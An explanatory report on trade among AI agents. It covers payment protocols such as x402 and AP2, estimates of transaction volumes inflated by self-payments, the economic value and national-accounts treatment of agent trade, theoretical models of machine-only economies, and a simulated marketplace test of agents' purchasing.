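# Trade, Disputes and Coalitions among AI Agents: Economic and Political Effects, and How People Would Understand Them

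## What a transaction between AI agents is, and how much of it there is now

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Since 2025, payment companies and software developers have given these programs ways to spend money, such as a wallet of digital dollars, a card credential or a balance on a platform. Many of the purchases are tiny, such as a database query or a few seconds of computing, and no shopper sees them. Sometimes the seller is an AI agent too. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to study what happens when agents pay, hire and bargain with one another. They ask whether this trade produces anything people value, how it affects ordinary markets, who settles a failed deal, and how to interpret agents that act together or produce talk of strikes and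 unions.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, such as a traveller who wants a flight or a firm whose software needs data. An AI-to-AI transaction is an exchange of money, credits, work or access in which agents on both sides choose or accept the terms without a human approving that particular exchange. A person may still have set the budget, picked the market and written the instructions. The linked markets in which agents transact this way make up an agent economy.

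Industry usage is looser. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, calls a payment agentic if an autonomous software agent initiates and settles it for a user with no human involved at that moment, regardless of who or what receives it. Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, is stricter. In remarks quoted by Tech Times, he describes most current agents as language models "paired with a credit card" and regards this as assisted checkout.

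Agents also have to be told apart from ordinary automation. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, a payment standard that Google began, gives a usable test. A participant is agentic if a large language model handles its messages, so that the same input may not give the same output, and non-agentic if fixed code does all the work. By this test, a scheduled script that buys the same data every hour is not an agent. Much of the trouble with the statistics comes from this distinction.

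### Five cases

| Case | Who chooses the terms | Whose money moves | AI-to-AI transaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sub-agents inside one firm's software | The sub-agents, within rules the firm's developers wrote | None leaves the firm | Yes, but with one principal on both sides |
| Two trading algorithms | The programs, within limits their firms set | The two firms' | Only if AI models pick the orders |
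| An agent buys from an ordinary shop | The shop's staff post a price and the agent accepts it | The user's | No, only the buyer is an agent |
| Two personal agents haggle for their owners | The agents, within their owners' instructions | The owners' | Yes |
| An agent hires another agent with funds it earned | The two agents | That of whoever owns the first agent's wallet | Yes |

The sub-agents meet the definition because they pass work to each other without a person approving it. But one firm owns them all, so the exchange makes nobody richer or poorer, and the firm can change the internal price at any time. Trading algorithms move real money between rival owners, but they follow fixed rules, so they are not AI agents.

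*Agentic payments from the ground up*, research that Visa commissioned and carried out with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes macro commerce from micro commerce. In macro commerce, an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person. Micro commerce consists of small, frequent payments from one piece of software to another, typically for an API call, which is a request for data or computation. Micro commerce is closer to trade between AI agents, but it is not the same thing, because the seller may not be an AI agent. For example, a company may sell weather data at a fixed price through an ordinary web server.

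Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested haggling between personal AI agents on its own staff. According to Tech Times, it disclosed the experiment, called Project Deal, in April 2026. The agents represented 69 employees, who had $100 each, in a classified-ads marketplace and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Employees whose agents ran on more capable models got measurably better outcomes.

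An agent that spends its own earnings differs from these only in the source of the money. It sells a service, keeps the payment in its wallet and uses that money to hire a second agent. No principal added money to the wallet for that purpose, though a principal controls it.

In all five cases, the AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, make contracts, or sue and be sued in its own name. The money in its wallet belongs to a person or a firm, and the law attributes what the agent does to people or firms, though it is often unclear which ones. Visa lists four parties who might be responsible if an agent buys the wrong thing: the user who delegated the purchase, the operator of the agent's platform, the model's developer and the seller. Who bears the loss depends on rules that were not written for such delegation. Banks run into the problem earlier, because their customer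 checks identify human beings. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) describes the move from those checks to an identity for agents as a significant point of friction.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent that plans deliveries needs a weather forecast and finds a company that sells forecasts by the request. With x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, the agent sends its payment in the same web traffic that carries the forecast. The standard is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange pages. HTTP's engineers reserved the code in 1997, but it went unused for decades. The sequence below follows Coinbase's technical documentation, *x402*, and its shorter guide, *How it works*.

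1. Request. The agent sends an ordinary web request to the seller's server.
2. Price quote. The server answers with code 402 and a list of the payments it accepts: how much, to whom, in which currency and on which network. The price may be fixed, or the buyer may authorise a maximum and pay only for actual use.
3. Limits. The sequence has no step for these. In practice the limit is the balance of the wallet. A developer fills it with stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar, and the agent then pays as it works, without asking a person about each purchase.
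4. Payment. The agent picks an option, signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server usually passes this to a facilitator, a third party that checks it. If the check succeeds, the server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator then submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and waits for confirmation.
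5. Delivery. The server returns the forecast with a confirmation of payment.
6. Record. The ledger keeps the two wallet addresses, the amount and the time.

This order protects the seller, because the server sends the forecast only after the money has moved. No step checks whether the forecast is any good, so the buyer has no similar protection. The ledger also does not record the web exchange that led to the payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other authorised transfer of the same technical type in USDC, the stablecoin that nearly all x402 sellers ask for.

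AP2 covers user authorisation, for which x402 relies on the wallet balance. Its main tool is the mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what the user authorised. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes a first version with Intent and Cart Mandates. Version 0.2, which Splunk's *The Agent Economy* dates to April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the firms that release and process the payment. Google has since handed governance of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

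A user might want an agent to buy running shoes overnight. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which set constraints on the purchase, and the user signs them on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may run. AP2 requires this because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. The mandates contain the agent's public key so that no other program can use them, and the specification recommends an expiry time just long enough for the task. The agent then finds shoes, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the basket.

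Next the agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. A hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, ties the closed mandates to the basket, so any later change would be detectable. The merchant and the provider of the payment credential each use fixed code to check that the closed mandates satisfy the constraints in the open ones. If they do, the charge goes through and signed receipts come back. The agent may not present another open mandate until it holds a rejection receipt for the previous one, which stops it from approving several baskets under one authorization. The procedure is shorter when the user is present, because the user sees the final basket and signs for it directly.

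An x402 entry proves that money went from one address to another, while AP2's mandates and receipts prove what the user allowed and what each party saw. The signature on AP2's closed mandate also shows whether a person or an agent approved the purchase. But version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another, although its designers consider this possible in principle. If the first agent hires a second to find the shoes, the specification has no settled way to extend the signed record to the second.

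### How many payments there are

Nearly all the public figures are for the payment standard x402, because it settles on open ledgers. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, compares four payment standards and finds that x402 is the only one whose full volume outsiders can observe. Public counts exclude work that sub-agents pass to one another inside a firm and purchases on private card networks.

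By late April 2026, about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million x402 transactions worth roughly $50 million, according to Tech Times. The Block's *Coinbase-incubated x402 protocol unveils app-store for AI bots* gave the same figures and called the 69,000 an estimate. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Opens Services Marketplace for Agentic Commerce* reported that Coinbase's own release that month also gave $50 million, but with 480,000 agents. The PYMNTS article put the number of transactions at 165,000, presumably an error for 165 million. The two agent counts differ by a factor of about seven, which may be because one covers live agents and the other every agent to date.

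The totals for money and payments vary too. The largest comes from the trading firm Keyrock, which OpenZeppelin cites. The most detailed comes from *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a census of x402 on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase incubated.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Times | To late April 2026 | 165 million | about $50 million | None stated |
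| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | None stated |
| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Wash and test activity removed |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Known facilitators only |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Known facilitators only |

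The estimates for nearly the same twelve months range from $15 million to $73 million, partly because they define an x402 payment differently. On Base, Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million transfers with the technical form of an x402 payment, worth $772 million. When they counted only transfers relayed by a known facilitator, the number fell by less than 3 per cent, but the value fell to $44.1 million.

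A bigger problem is that operators pay themselves. Ling and colleagues traced the money into and out of each wallet, grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or a telltale address pattern, and checked whether payments reached anyone outside the group. In 21.2 per cent of payments, carrying 54 per cent of the value, the money provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money circled inside a sealed group. Another 63.8 per cent of payments stayed within one linked group that was not fully sealed. These payments are not evidence of independent buyers, but they need not be fraud, since a platform moving money among wallets it holds for customers would look the same. Only 15 per cent of payments reached a party outside any group the researchers could identify.

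In a November 2025 campaign, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves and stopped within the same two seconds. An operator called lnpay used $10,000 to fund 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments into lnpay's own hub. The hub sent 98 per cent of its income straight back to the original funder. Those wallets also received $1.26 million in x402 payments, of which $314 came from outside the group. Someone who saw only one of these wallets could have taken it for an agent that spends what it earns.

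Operators can inflate the count at almost no cost because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would also pay. They put independent trade on Base between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments from outside any identified group to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and the upper figure counts all payments they could not show to be fictitious. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some buyers and sellers may have undetected links. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base lead to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

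Payments on Base also don't form chains of trade. They go from many wallets to one hub and stop there, and the large hubs share almost no customers. If agents commonly hired other agents, which then bought from a third, money would pass through intermediaries and sometimes flow back. A legitimate billing system also collects money from many wallets in one hub, so this pattern doesn't prove manipulation, but it doesn't look like a market in which agents deal with many others.

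This evidence doesn't show how many of the payers are AI agents. Hodge stresses that a scheduled job, a load test and an agent all leave the same entry, so he estimates a range. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A permissive test then counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required activity across several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed accounted for between 0.6 per cent (strict) and 7.5 per cent (permissive) of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The true share could be higher, because both tests assume that an agent's purchases vary, and Hodge concedes that they would misclassify an agent that does one job and buys from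 one service at one price.

His estimate also covers only buyers. Nobody has measured how many of the sellers were agents, so the share of his total that was strictly AI-to-AI is unknown. The number of payments that a person triggered or confirmed is also unknown, but it is probably not small. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, agents can propose payments, but approval steps in their wallets still hinder fully autonomous ones.

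Whether the trade is growing depends on the measure. Artemis data in the same article show monthly x402 volume falling from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, and the monthly number of payments peaking at 4.85 million in December. Even twelve months at that peak would not reach the 109.6 million payments that Visa cites from Artemis, so the two series must count different things. The newest figures suggest growth. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Chainalysis showing that cumulative x402 payments on Base passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, with more than 87 per cent of them under ten cents. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90 per cent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30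 days, up from roughly 71 per cent a year earlier.

Refills of that kind suggest that developers are paying for continuing work rather than one-off trials. But a script that funded many wallets and started them all paying at once would produce the same pattern, and in one large group that Ling and colleagues examined, 70 per cent of the payers made their first payment on the same day. Until someone applies the Chainalysis measures to wallets outside such groups, the case for rapid growth in real trade is weak.

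### Retail checkout and the card networks

OpenAI tried the shop case at scale with Instant Checkout, which let people buy from merchants inside ChatGPT. It launched in September 2025 on a protocol that OpenAI had developed with the payment company Stripe, and OpenAI withdrew this first version in March 2026. By then, Tech Times reports, roughly a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live, OpenAI had no system for collecting sales tax, and users were willing to ask ChatGPT what to buy but not to pay there. Splunk describes a narrower plan since then, built around large retailers. Instant Checkout's problems came from selling physical goods to hesitant people, so we can infer little from its failure about an agent that buys a forecast from a server.

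Payment companies have invested in payments between machines. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in mid-March 2026, and it settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Amazon Web Services added x402 payments to its agent platform on 7 May. On 10 June Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) describes it as a service for fast, frequent, low-value payments among agents, across cards, stablecoins and other methods, with more than 30 initial partners. Card networks have reason to adapt because a fixed card fee can exceed the price of a purchase worth a few cents. In July the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the operational launch of a body to govern x402, with 40 members, including Mastercard and Visa.

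Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, now speaks of a turning point and credits consumer products that act as personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports his claim without transaction volumes, and Lambert has a commercial interest in making it. The article also describes a Mastercard demonstration, using a tool that runs on x402, in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to run a social media campaign. The agent pays for advertising space and acquires images, music and a script. If the script comes from a library with posted prices, the agent is an ordinary customer. If it comes from another agent that quotes for the job, and the granola bar maker approves only the $400 budget, the purchase is an AI-to-AI transaction.

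## When trade among agents creates economic value

A budget like the granola bar maker's $400 could pass through several agents before an advertisement runs, and adding up every payment would count the same money more than once. Economists avoid this by separating turnover, the sum of all sales, from value added, the sale value of a producer's output minus the cost of the goods and services used up in making it. They also distinguish output that goes to final use (consumption, investment or export) from output that becomes an input to further production. No sum of payments directly measures how well off people are.

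Suppose a person pays agent A $10 for a report. A pays agent B $3 for data, B pays agent C $2 for computing, and C pays a power company $1 for electricity. For simplicity, assume the power company buys nothing.

| Seller | Sales | Purchases | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $10 | $3 | $7 |
| Agent B | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| Agent C | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Power company | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Total | $16 | $6 | $10 |

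Turnover is $16, but value added is $10, which is what the person paid. The payments between producers cancel, because each one is a cost to one producer and income to another. If A gathered the data and ran the computing itself, buying only the electricity, turnover would fall to $11 and value added would still be $10. So payment totals like those for x402 depend partly on how many separate agents a job passes through.

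The $10 counts as final use because a person consumes the report. If a furniture company bought it to plan deliveries, the report would be an input and the furniture would be the final use. Neither figure measures how much the report helped. A buyer who would have paid $25 is $15 better off, while one who makes a bad decision because the report was wrong may be worse off, and the accounts show $10 in both cases.

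### Trading in circles and reinvesting everything

Suppose A and B each buy a $3 service from the other a thousand times, and nobody uses the result. Each sells $3,000 worth and buys $3,000 worth, so their combined turnover is $6,000, but value added and final use are zero. If running the services takes $20 of electricity, the agents' combined value added is minus $20 and the power company's is plus $20, so the total is still zero. But the agents have used up electricity that someone could have used for something else. The sealed groups of wallets that Ling and colleagues traced on Base have much the same structure.

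Statisticians get this right only if they classify the purchases as inputs. If the owners of A and B both recorded the services as investments in software, each would appear to have added almost $3,000, and GDP would rise by $6,000 with no real increase in output.

In a harder case, agents earn money and spend all of it on new data centres. GDP counts investment as final spending, so it can rise by the full value of the data centres even though no person consumes more. It rises by less, or not at all, if the builders leave other projects to do the work or the chips are imported.

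Investment usually benefits people later, when they buy services that run on the new data centres. If the agents reinvest forever, nobody gets that benefit. Net domestic product subtracts depreciation, so the agents add nothing to it once their yearly spending only replaces worn-out machines. But they still add to it while the stock of data centres is growing, so one has to look at consumption to see that nobody has gained.

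### Who gets the income in the national accounts

The System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, assigns production and income to institutional units. Its 2025 edition defines these as entities that can own assets, incur liabilities and transact with others in their own right. Households, corporations and governments qualify, but an AI agent does not because it is not a legal person, so statisticians treat it like other software that a household or company uses. If a company runs agent A, the $7 is part of that company's value added. If the same company ran all three agents, the $3 and $2 payments would normally count as internal transfers, leaving one producer with $10 of sales and $1 of purchases.

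The accounts require an owner because they also record what happens to income after someone receives it. The recipient spends it, saves it or pays it out, and their assets and debts change as a result.

In future, the owner could be the agent itself. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss giving agents legal personhood modelled on the corporation's, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. Such an agent might count as an institutional unit, but it still wouldn't be a consumer, because corporations have no final consumption in the national accounts. Only households, governments and the non-profit institutions that serve households do. By analogy, electricity the agent bought for itself would be an input, and a new server would be an investment.

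### Could agents create value without human labour?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that current trends could lead to a global economy in which agents "generate economic value independently of human labor". They don't set out the argument in steps, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Agents can do all the work in some chain of production.
2. They can buy the other inputs they need, such as data and power, without a person having to work on each order.
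3. Somebody wants the result enough to pay for it.
4. The payment is larger than the cost of the bought-in inputs.

If all four premises hold, the agents' owners earn value added from a job on which no person worked. The owner of a car park with an automatic barrier already does this on nights when no staff are there, because part of value added has always been a return on capital. According to Tomašev and colleagues, earlier inventions raised productivity in one or a few narrow areas at a time, whereas agents could be "flexible" capital that takes on many kinds of cognitive work. This flexibility makes the first premise more plausible for a long chain of different tasks, at least when the product is digital.

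The second premise is much easier to satisfy for one extra report than for a whole economy. Producing the report may take no additional human labour, but people built the data centre, make the chips and repair the power lines. In an economy without human labour, agents and robots would have to do all of that too.

The third premise is not about labour, but the argument fails without it. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, writing that an agent economy completely sealed off from the human one "would be useless". Agents might still need people as customers even if they stopped needing them as workers.

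Competition could undermine the fourth premise, and people might be better off for it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the supply of agents would be virtually unlimited and they would have little power to set prices. If competition cut the price of the $10 report to $4 and A's costs stayed the same, value added would fall by $6 and the buyer would be $6 better off.

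Even if all four premises hold for one company, total production may not rise. In *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, Barkan (2024) models an economy in which a new technology lets capital work without labour, and finds that higher productivity does not always bring growth. In the model, one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer, so the result may not apply to competitive markets.

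### How trade among agents could add value

Suppose a designer would do a small job for $9 and a café owner would pay up to $12 for it. The trade would be worth $3 to the two of them together. But if finding each other and agreeing on terms takes $4 worth of their time, they won't trade. If their agents can do the searching and bargaining for ten cents, the trade goes ahead and leaves them $2.90 better off together.

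Shahidi and colleagues base their argument on savings like these. Their title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who stressed in 1937 how much transaction costs, such as those of learning prices, negotiating and monitoring compliance, shape the way firms organise. Agents could do much of this work at very low marginal cost. Economists call the demand for agents derived demand, because people want them for the results they produce. For example, someone might have an agent compile a price list for gas grills to get a better grill or to save effort. Shahidi and colleagues think the larger effect may come from projects that people would not otherwise attempt.

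The exceptions include transaction costs that are themselves a kind of consumption. As an example, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides also titled *The Coasean Singularity?*, cite an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes. GDP is also a poor measure of savings in transaction costs. It excludes the hours people spend comparing prices, so saving those hours does not raise GDP, but a fee for the agent that saves them does.

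Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, focus on the effort that communication takes. Someone who wants a new tax preparer may stay with the old one because she would have to explain her finances again. Her agent could pass the details to an agent at the new firm. It helps if the business has an agent too, because an agent using an ordinary website can ask only what the site's forms allow. Many caterers, for example, have a basic contact form and leave unusual requests to staff. Rothschild and colleagues also expect agents to make very small sales worthwhile. A reader's agent could pay a newspaper for only the parts of a story that the reader hasn't seen.

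Easier communication also helps agents specialise, because specialists have to coordinate with one another. In one scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, a robot offers a fee to another robot that is closer to a job to do it. Before accepting, the second robot can pay an online agent, which knows where other robots are, to check whether the fee is fair. The gains here come from differences in location and information. Two copies of the same model with the same tools and data would have less reason to trade, because neither would start out better than the other at anything.

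For specialisation to last, useful contributors have to get paid. Tomašev and colleagues want credit for a result to pass from the agent that serves the user to the agents it relied on, and so on down the chain. Payment would depend on how useful each contribution was, which would encourage agents to improve their work and find niches. Ordinary prices do only part of this, since B in the report example gets its $3 whether or not the data improved the report.

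Even when a shared ledger proves which agents took part, it is hard to work out how useful each contribution was. If four agents produce a $10 report that would be worthless if any one of them were missing, each can claim that its absence would have cost $10. Those claims add up to $40, so dividing the $10 requires another rule.

### When agents trade badly

An agent can also make trades that its principal would not have wanted. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce friction in markets, but they stress that nobody can fully specify a person's preferences in advance. An agent working from an incomplete description may buy the wrong things, and when many agents do this, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The errors would cancel out if each buyer were small relative to the market and the errors were independent and zero on average. But copies of one model may well share a bias,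 and then their errors would add up.

Small errors in how agents represent people can cancel out the benefit of easier search. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an infinite population of other clones for a partner on their owners' behalf. Each clone represents its owner slightly wrongly. When enough characteristics matter to the match, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their clones.

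Bargaining has a similar problem. A negotiator who can credibly refuse a mediocre offer often gets a better one, and owners can, in principle, make their agents as stubborn as they like. If the designer's agent refuses anything under $11 and the café owner's agent refuses anything over $10, the job doesn't happen, even though any price between $9 and $12 would have suited both people. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which owners keep making their agents tougher and destroy the gains from trade.

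Making transactions easier can also harm others. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI-written cover letters can flood employers and make good candidates harder to find. Sellers may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question. Nearly all of these mechanisms come from economic theory or from comparisons with human markets, so they don't show how large the gains from trade between agents would be.

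### When machines are the buyers

Horton and colleagues assume that people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them. The economist Anton Korinek studies what happens without that assumption in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). He describes humans and machines in the same way, whereas economists, he notes, normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that absorb investment. In his description, both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, supply work, and grow or shrink in number depending on how many resources they get.

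In his simplest version, output is Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α). T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. A unit of human labour needs s_h of output to sustain itself, and a unit of machine labour needs s_m. The economy can support more humans with machines than without them only if (1−α)A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h. If α is one half, a machine's productivity per unit of upkeep has to be more than twice a human's for it to add more output than it uses.

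At one extreme of the model in Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), humans own everything and machines receive only their upkeep. Korinek says one could also call these machines "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, there are no humans, and machines produce solely for machines. The economy still functions, and Korinek calls it a fallacy that humans are needed to provide demand. He adds that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness, and gives computer viruses as an example of something that takes resources without owning any.

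In Korinek's model, if machines keep getting more productive, human labour eventually loses its value and the human population shrinks towards zero. This doesn't happen if machines own nothing, if they have no use for the scarce resources that go into human consumption, or if they need something that only human labour provides.

Korinek's model shows that a machine-only economy could keep running. Whether it would produce anything of value depends on whose use counts as final. A national accountant treats a machine's upkeep as a cost, so once the number of machines stopped growing, all output would go on upkeep and net product would be zero. Korinek, by contrast, models upkeep for machines in the same way as food for humans.

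Korinek also sees early signs of such an economy in large technology companies, which spend heavily on improving themselves while shareholders have little control. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his estimate that this part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy almost stagnated. This is weak evidence that machines already buy for themselves. The companies have human owners, and they may invest heavily because they expect people to buy their services later.

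*Ascended Economy?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes how a machine-only economy might come about. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would show every sign of growth and be, in his words, "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

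He also gives a version with just two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and accepts steel as payment, while the other uses mining robots to produce steel and accepts robots as payment. They could supply each other forever even if no one else wanted steel or robots. Unlike A and B, who trade useless services, they would accumulate real assets, so GDP would include any growth in the stock of robots as investment.

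Alexander doubts that anyone would create such a closed loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and investment traces back to human savers in the same way. Nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop, so one could arise only by accident. He also sees a risk that small errors accumulate. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each makes a small error in serving the next, what the mine produces may end up far from anything people want.

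One of his readers, Graeme, replied that nobody can replace the consumer. Even if most people became economically irrelevant, a few million very rich owners of AI systems would remain, and people would still control how quickly they handed decisions over to AI. This makes it less likely that the economy would suddenly stop serving human demand, but an economy that served only a few million people would still leave almost everyone without its benefits.

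Robin Hanson made a different objection in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the book review in which Alexander first raised the idea. Hanson's book is about ems, software copies of human brains, and he complained that Alexander couldn't see any moral value in minds devoted to work. If the machines in a closed loop had lives that mattered, the loop would not be pointless, even if humans consumed nothing it produced. But Hanson's argument is about copies of human minds, and it gives no reason to think that today's AI agents have such lives.

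*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a formal counterpart to Alexander's accident. It models an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce output. Software in each machine divides that output between new machines and goods for people, and each new machine inherits the software of the machine that made it.

Suppose that output is twice the square root of the number of machines. People do best with one machine, which produces 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other. Suppose an error then creates a version of the software that puts 1.01 units into new machines. The faulty machines multiply about 1 per cent faster each round.

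A fault dies out if buyers can see exactly what the software does, because they pay less for faulty machines and firms then use fewer of them. But buyers who see only a noisy signal of performance can't reliably tell a slightly faulty machine from a sound one. Ely and Szentes prove that as a fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage the fault gives in multiplying. However good the signal, a small enough fault will spread, and the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce only more machines.

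In the illustration, the economy would reach that point with four machines, when all 4 units of output would go to replacing them. Output would have doubled, but human consumption would have fallen from 1 to 0. This is the extreme version of the data-centre case, in which GDP rises but everyone is worse off.

The result describes where the economy settles, not how fast it gets there. A fault that multiplies 1 per cent faster needs about 70 rounds to double its numbers relative to sound machines, which may give people time to notice and step in. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues more generally that people do the selecting and can plan ahead. Even in a ruthless market, they might favour docile and obedient systems, as breeders of domestic animals do. The paper accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.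 In Ely and Szentes's model, machines already pass on their own software, and buyers can't see small faults in it. The model's conclusion is therefore much less worrying as long as people choose and test the software for each new generation of machines.

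## How the effects reach human markets

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model end up producing only more machines, but even they would affect people, because they would use electricity that people could have used. Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy a sandbox. They treat its permeability, which is how much the sandbox and the human economy affect each other, as the main design choice. They sort sandboxes by permeability and by origin. People build intentional sandboxes for a purpose, such as safe testing, while emergent ones arise without an overall plan as people and firms adopt agents.

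| | Permeable boundary | Impermeable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent origin | Agents buy and sell in existing markets with ordinary money | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical |
| Intentional origin | A supervised pilot in which agents manage a university campus's energy grid | A simulated market with invented customers and shops |

The boundary between an agent economy and the human economy can be more or less permeable, and its permeability can change as the agent economy's rules change. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully permeable, emergent agent economy would be the same in practice as agents taking part in the existing economy, so the word "sandbox" hardly applies to it.

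### Why a permeable economy is the default

Tomašev and colleagues expect agent markets to be emergent and permeable unless somebody intervenes. Companies are deploying agents in many industries, and common standards let agents from different developers communicate, so linked markets can form without anyone designing the whole system. These markets will probably be permeable because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, who want ordinary money. The x402 payments fit this description, since nearly all the sellers ask for the dollar stablecoin USDC. When agents spend less, some firm's dollar income therefore falls.

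Making the economy less permeable would take coordination. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, meaning that it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it. Suppose ten marketplaces let agents trade, and one stops paying out in dollars to protect the outside economy. Sellers who need dollars move to the other nine, so that marketplace loses business while the economy as a whole stays about as permeable as before. The operators of all ten might prefer a rule that bound everyone, but each has a reason not to act first, since doing so would mean losing business to the others.

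This argument is weaker where most of the money passes through one firm. If the issuer of USDC limited how much people could redeem each day, most x402 trade would immediately become less permeable, at least until sellers switched to another coin. A government could impose a similar limit within its own territory.

### Prices of goods that agents and people both buy

In one scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and one gives way in return for a payment from the other. This kind of bargaining can also affect a traveller without an agent. Suppose a hotel has one room left at $120 and she would pay up to $130. If two agents bid for users who would pay $150 and $170, the room goes for a little over $150 and she has to look elsewhere. People can outbid one another too, but agents can bid on every suitable room in town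 with almost no effort. Rooms that used to go cheaply because few people noticed them would attract more bids.

Agents can also push prices down. If they compare every hotel, an overpriced one loses their business and may cut its posted price, which helps the traveller as well. But if the hotel can recognise agents, it may offer them a private discount and keep the posted price high for people who don't compare.

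How much pressure agents put on prices depends on how well they compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation built mainly by Microsoft researchers, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the data were synthetic, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items plus one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The researchers subtracted the price paid from that value and added up the results for all customers.

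When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the highest possible total. With a more realistic keyword search, the leading models did worse but still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of other features.

Longer lists of results led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list.

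The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in their mildest case. When GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

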